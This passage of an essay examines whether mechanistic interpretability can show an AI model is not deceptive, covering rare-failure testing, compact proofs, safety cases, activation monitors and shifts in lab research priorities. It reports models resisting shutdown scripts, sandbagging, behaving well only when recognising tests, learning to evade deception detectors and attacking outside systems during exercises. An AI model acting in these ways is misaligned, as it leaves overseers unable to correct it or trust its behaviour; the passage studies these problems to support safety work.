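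Ruling out other mechanisms is harder. One mechanism can hide another, as when an edit overrides a stored fact without deleting it. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Nanda says this effect can be so strong that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may answer "Rome" when a user mentions loving the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born. The coding assistant could likewise have a second route to its report, perhaps one that favours good news when a deadline is close, which the honest route usually overrides. Researchers can test for this by ablating the honest route and measuring what remains. The test puts a limit on how much other routes contribute on the tested prompts, but it would miss a route that is inactive on all of them.

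New inputs are a particular problem for agents. Many circuit studies explain a single token at the end of a short prompt, whereas an agent writes thousands of tokens, runs commands and reads the results, so each step changes the input to the next. Small failure rates also accumulate. If the honest route fails on 1 step in 10,000, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a task of 500 steps is

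$$1 - 0.9999^{500} \approx 4.9\%$$

A model's weights are the same on every input, so a mechanism that researchers have found is still there when the input changes, but the model may stop using it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to prove that an attention mechanism found on one input persists throughout a bounded neighbourhood of that input. An agent's inputs during a day's work are unlikely to stay within such a neighbourhood. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asks whether researchers could explain every small region of the data separately and still not explain the whole. A more practical option is to check during use that the known mechanism is active, and to treat any report produced without it as unexplained.

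Even a perfect account of how the assistant reports test results would not cover everything people mean by deception. The assistant could leave out a failure nobody asked about, hide an ability during an evaluation, or reason its way to the false conclusion that a real target is simulated. Wiblin raised the general objection with Nanda that if researchers understood 90 percent of what happens in a model, the deception could be in the other 10 percent, or in the last 1 percent. Earlier in the interview, Nanda had said that nobody should expect any field of safety research to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, and that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would still be very useful alongside other safeguards. This is a sensible policy, but it abandons the fourth premise. A developer who wants to keep the premise can narrow the claim to one harm, such as a model copying its own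 weights out of the company's network. Security staff can list the steps this would require, and researchers can then concentrate on the behaviours those steps involve.

Further training can make any of this out of date. Claude 3.5 Haiku began to give wrong answers when a user stated a harmful intent only after the final stages of its training, so an audit of the earlier version would have missed this. Nanda thinks that current methods of "unlearning", which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, mostly suppress it, and that breaking the suppression is much easier than teaching the model the same facts again. Training can also undermine an explanation directly. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways that the detector misses. Another commenter on Gao's essay says that this happens more slowly if developers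 use the detector only to choose between training methods. Developers can also repeat the analysis after every update, and each safety claim then applies to one version of the model.

### Showing that a mechanism is absent

To show that a part contributes to an answer, researchers need only one prompt. In the notation for interventions, they have to find a single input $x$ and a single replacement value $v$ for which

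$$y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A = v)) \neq y(x)$$

The claim "this model has no mechanism for deception" covers every input the model may receive and every combination of its parts. Even without counting neurons, GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can form $2^{144}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Nobody can check each one, so the claim would need an argument that covers them all together.

The claim also needs a definition of deception that researchers can apply to a model's internals. To deceive someone, a model has to represent what that person believes, predict how they will react to a sentence, and choose the sentence for its effect. A good teacher does all three, and a model that couldn't would be bad at much of its ordinary work. A deceptive model may therefore differ from an honest one in when and how it combines these abilities, and a search for a part dedicated to deception could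 miss that difference.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that researchers understand a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Knowing that one part of a network contributes to one answer may be enough for a practical goal such as correcting that answer, but claiming that the network does not deceive requires being able to predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

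A failed search can still be evidence, if researchers know how good the search is. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden deceptive mechanism. The auditor's method finds 80 percent of the mechanisms that colleagues have deliberately planted in other models, and it never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

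If the method finds just 30 percent of the mechanisms that arise on their own, the probability falls only to 7.2 percent. In the sandbagging game, the auditors missed one of two planted cases and raised three false alarms in their first round, so 80 percent is probably too high an estimate of the detection rate.

### A test of a thousand prompts

Ordinary testing has a similar difficulty with rare events. Suppose a harmful mechanism acts on a proportion $p$ of prompts, and a developer tests $n$ prompts drawn at random from real use. If the mechanism always causes a visible failure, the chance that the test misses it is

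$$(1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and $n$ at 1,000, this is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90 percent. The developer will most likely see a clean result and release the model. If users then send it 10 million prompts a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day.

The developer can also calculate an upper limit on the failure rate after seeing no failures in $n$ prompts. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is the value of $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For 1,000 prompts this is about 0.3 percent, 30 times the true rate in the example.

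| Prompts tested | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure | Upper bound on failure rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.003% |

Knowledge of the mechanism could make such a test much more efficient. Suppose analysts have found that the failure can occur only when a certain feature is active, and that the feature is active on 1 prompt in 500. All the failures then fall within this group of prompts, where the failure rate is 500 in 10,000, or 5 percent. A developer who tests only prompts from this group has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in 59 prompts. To collect 1,000 such prompts, the developer could run the model on 500,000 logged prompts and keep those that activate the feature.

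If all 1,000 produced no failure, the failure rate within the group would be at most 0.3 percent, and the rate over all prompts at most 0.3 percent of 1/500, or 6 in a million. The ordinary test gave a bound of 3,000 in a million with the same number of scored answers. The whole improvement depends on the assumption that the failure cannot occur without the feature. If $q$ is the proportion of prompts on which the feature is active, $p_1$ the failure rate on those prompts and $p_0$ the rate on all the others, then

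$$p = q\,p_1 + (1 - q)\,p_0$$

The targeted test puts an upper bound only on $p_1$. A second route to the failure would raise $p_0$, and the developer would still need ordinary testing to bound $p_0$.

Analysts could also activate the feature artificially and see what the model does, without waiting for a prompt to do so. This would be quicker, but it might put the model into states that no real prompt produces. They could also read the weights to learn which inputs would activate the feature, then write test prompts that nobody has sent yet.

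None of these figures holds if the model behaves differently when tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no misaligned responses in a set of safety tests that it often recognised as tests. A bound of 0.3 percent from those tests would describe only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

### Proofs built from an explanation

Unlike testing, which only samples a model's inputs, a proof can cover all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small transformers into proofs of the models' accuracy. Proof is the strictest standard researchers have applied to a mechanistic explanation, because any gap in the explanation weakens the guarantee.

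Their models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP block. Let $M$ be the model, $t$ an input, $l$ the right answer, and $f$ a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers wrote programs $C$ that read the model's weights and return a number $b$, and proved that this number can never exceed the model's true accuracy:

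$$C(M) = b \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(l,\,t)}\big[f(l, M(t))\big]$$

The simplest such program runs the model on every input. This is possible here because there are only $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, inputs. On average, the 151 trained models were 99.92 percent accurate. This method requires no understanding of the model, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length.

To find a shorter proof, the researchers first explained how the models work. The head attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a 12 gets almost 12 times as much attention as a 10. The head then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the head hardly matter.

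One proof uses only part of this explanation. For the input 5, 9, 30, 12, for example, the researchers prove that if the model answers correctly whenever the 30 and the final 12 appear with only 5s or only 9s, in any arrangement, then it also answers correctly when 5 and 9 both appear. They therefore only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers. This cuts the computation by a factor of about 4 million and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent.

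Shorter proofs have to use the rest of the explanation. Gross and colleagues assume that any part of the model considered unimportant in the explanation takes whatever value would do the most damage. They call this pessimal ablation, and it is much stricter than mean ablation.

Such assumptions can be needlessly pessimistic. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, $y$ and $-y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. The score is always 0, but taking the worst case of each term separately gives 0 for $y$ and −10 for $-y$, so the score appears able to fall as low as −10. The researchers avoid some of this pessimism by moving the shared variation into one term before taking the worst cases. The table shows how much difference this makes.

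| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without moving shared variation | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Also simplify two of the matrices, with crude limits on the error | 0.0003% | 4 million |

The guarantees also depend on how faithful the explanation is. Some of the proofs treat the head's attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. The closer this was to the truth for a given model, the higher the accuracy that a proof of the same length could guarantee. Proofs can therefore be used to measure the quality of an explanation, even when nobody needs the guarantee.

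Small errors are the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. Suppose 100 parts of a model each add an unexplained error of 0.1, positive or negative, to a score. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 10. If the right answer leads by 3, the model will nearly always be correct, but a proof that allows for the worst case can't guarantee that it will be. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical errors, which would no longer be proofs.

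Later work has extended parts of this approach. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple written program on every input in a declared set. If it does not, the solver can return a counterexample. The paper does not aim to verify whole language models. *BlockCert* (2025) applies a machine-checked theorem to TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters. However, the theorem relies on a measured error for each block, so its conclusion is only as general as those measurements. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that both the proofs of Gross and colleagues and a later method for finding circuits with guarantees are still limited to small models.

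Larger proofs would not be enough for a claim about safety. A guarantee of 95.3 percent accuracy allows almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and a rare deceptive mechanism could cause some of them. A proof also needs a formal statement of what the model should do. This is easy to write for "output the largest number", but there is no agreed version for "do not mislead the user".

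### What a safety case can use

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long relied on safety cases. In a safety case for an AI model, the developer could argue that the model cannot cause a certain harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not try to cause it. Interpretability evidence has a different role in each argument.

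If the developer says that the model lacks an ability, the main worry is that the model may be hiding it. Internal evidence of concealment would defeat the argument, but finding none adds little support unless researchers know how often their method detects concealment when it is present. Training the model further on correct answers is currently a better test, as it was in the sandbagging game.

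A developer who relies on safeguards can use a probe or other internal monitor as one of them without explaining the model completely. The developer has to show how often the monitor catches dangerous behaviour, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it misses the same cases as the other safeguards. Suppose one monitor checks the model's written reasoning, another checks its activations, and each misses 10 percent of attacks. Together they miss 1 percent if their errors are independent, but up to 10 percent if both miss the same attacks.

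An argument that the model would not try to cause harm depends on all five premises. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and such confidence would do the most damage in this kind of argument. A partial explanation can still support the argument by ruling out a specific alternative, such as that the model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

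*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers questions using only that list. This could produce evidence in a more convenient form, because a person could inspect the list and see what each answer was based on. A commenter thinks that safety cases based on this kind of "concept bottleneck" are very promising, and later suggested testing them with prompts unlike those used in training. But the bottleneck restricts only the assistant, so the model under study could still act on information that never reaches the list.

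### Amodei's goal and the sceptics

In a 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He argued that capabilities were advancing so fast that the field was in a race to understand models before they became too powerful. Meeting this goal would take less than showing from a circuit that a system is safe, because a method that detects most problems can miss some and does not have to explain the behaviours it does not flag. The goal is still ambitious, because "most" has to include problems that researchers did not plant and do not already suspect.

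Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the same year that the search for mechanisms was misguided. They see large AI models as complex systems, like brains or the weather, whose behaviour researchers should not expect to reduce to a few parts that a person can understand. They recommended studying patterns of activity across the whole network, from the top down. Circuits have explained only a small share of each model, and they change with the wording of a task, which supports this view. But researchers have also used circuits to make correct predictions, such as that a model would make errors on long nested lists, which would be surprising if there were no mechanisms of a useful size to find. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replied to the field's critics in general that the field's success stories were increasing quickly.

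The two approaches are also closer in practice than you would expect from the argument. Researchers who began by studying mechanisms now use steering vectors and probes as standard tools, and these work on directions in a model's activations without tracing circuits.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that he had once hoped for an enormous but unlikely success and now expected a moderate but likely one. In December 2025 his team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Nanda and colleagues gave several reasons: learned dictionaries still leave large errors, self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret, and models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the leading ones.

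The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem that researchers can study in current models. It tries the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and saw that it seemed confused by instructions both to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt said that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team stopped there without using any internal methods. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation does not cover every model.

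Proxy tasks also changed the team's view of sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing their reconstruction errors without learning how small the errors needed to be. It learned more by testing whether classifiers built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, as predicted. They mostly didn't, and the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

Nanda and colleagues write in a footnote to the announcement that they think networks contain some clear structure, which determines the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules. They are willing to ignore the tail or just limit its effects. This is reasonable for finding out why a model usually does something, but it is a problem for claims about safety, because a failure on 1 prompt in 10,000 could easily come from the tail.

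Critics think the pragmatic approach could also slow the science. The first commenter on the announcement argues that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and asks how Newton or Darwin could have justified their work in advance by its practical benefits. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers in the field should follow their curiosity, but say that members of their own team disagree about how many. Another worry is that research judged by a safety metric has to compete with simpler methods that aren't meant to explain anything. Work that improves understanding but not the metric may then lose support, even if later methods would have depended on it.

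### The case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, argued that ambitious interpretability was still viable. The essay compares current practice to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time. It compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see the program's whole state and often discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that full understanding is more likely to remain useful when AI systems change, because a developer who knows why a safety method works can tell which changes would break it.

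Gao cites work on weight-sparse models as evidence of progress. In that work, researchers explained behaviours about as complex as the one with Mary and John using only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (single dimensions within a head). The earlier circuit used 26 whole heads, though Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the researchers trained the readable models from scratch. The next target would be a fully readable model as capable as GPT-1, a small language model from 2018.

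In the top comment on the essay, a reader questions what "fully understand" could mean, since no person can hold all the details of a large model in mind. Someone could instead study one question about the model at length, but to be certain of the answer they would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere that makes it wrong, which again requires knowing the whole model. The commenter used to be more hopeful about settling for an answer that is probably right, but says that self-repair and attention heads that lower the right answer's score make even this hard in practice. The commenter also doubts whether such a modest goal still differs from the pragmatic one.

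Another commenter defends the ambitious goal, arguing that pragmatic methods usually look for a warning signal and then act on it, which gives a model under training an incentive to hide the signal. Someone who understood the cause of the problem could correct it directly and rely less on the signal. This seems to me the strongest argument for continuing the ambitious work, but it assumes that researchers will reach the necessary understanding in time.

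The ambitious side gained support in 2026. Cammarata wrote that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability might be far better than he had feared, because researchers could study a network's neurons directly. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with his employer, Goodfire, about an acquisition or partnership. It also reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Researchers still don't know how the readable neurons combine.

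### Anthropic's shift to monitoring

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in its priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to basic research on how models think and generalise.

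One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers can learn less from what a model writes, they have a greater need for monitors that read its activations. Another reason is the growing number of real incidents, such as the attacks on outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Investigators want to know what the model represented when it acted and what in its situation influenced its decision.

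Investigating a harmful action that has already happened requires much less than proving that a system is safe. The researchers know which behaviour to explain and have the input that produced it. They can change that input or the model's activations and see whether the action still occurs. Their conclusion may help the developer prevent similar cases, even if it does not cover other kinds of failure.

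A monitor reads the model's activations on each input as it arrives, so the developer doesn't need to predict every input in advance. But rare failures are difficult for monitors too. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless ones. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, there will be about 100 false alarms for every correct one. The developer can send flagged actions to a slower, more accurate check, but that check won't see the 5 percent of harmful actions that the monitor missed. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
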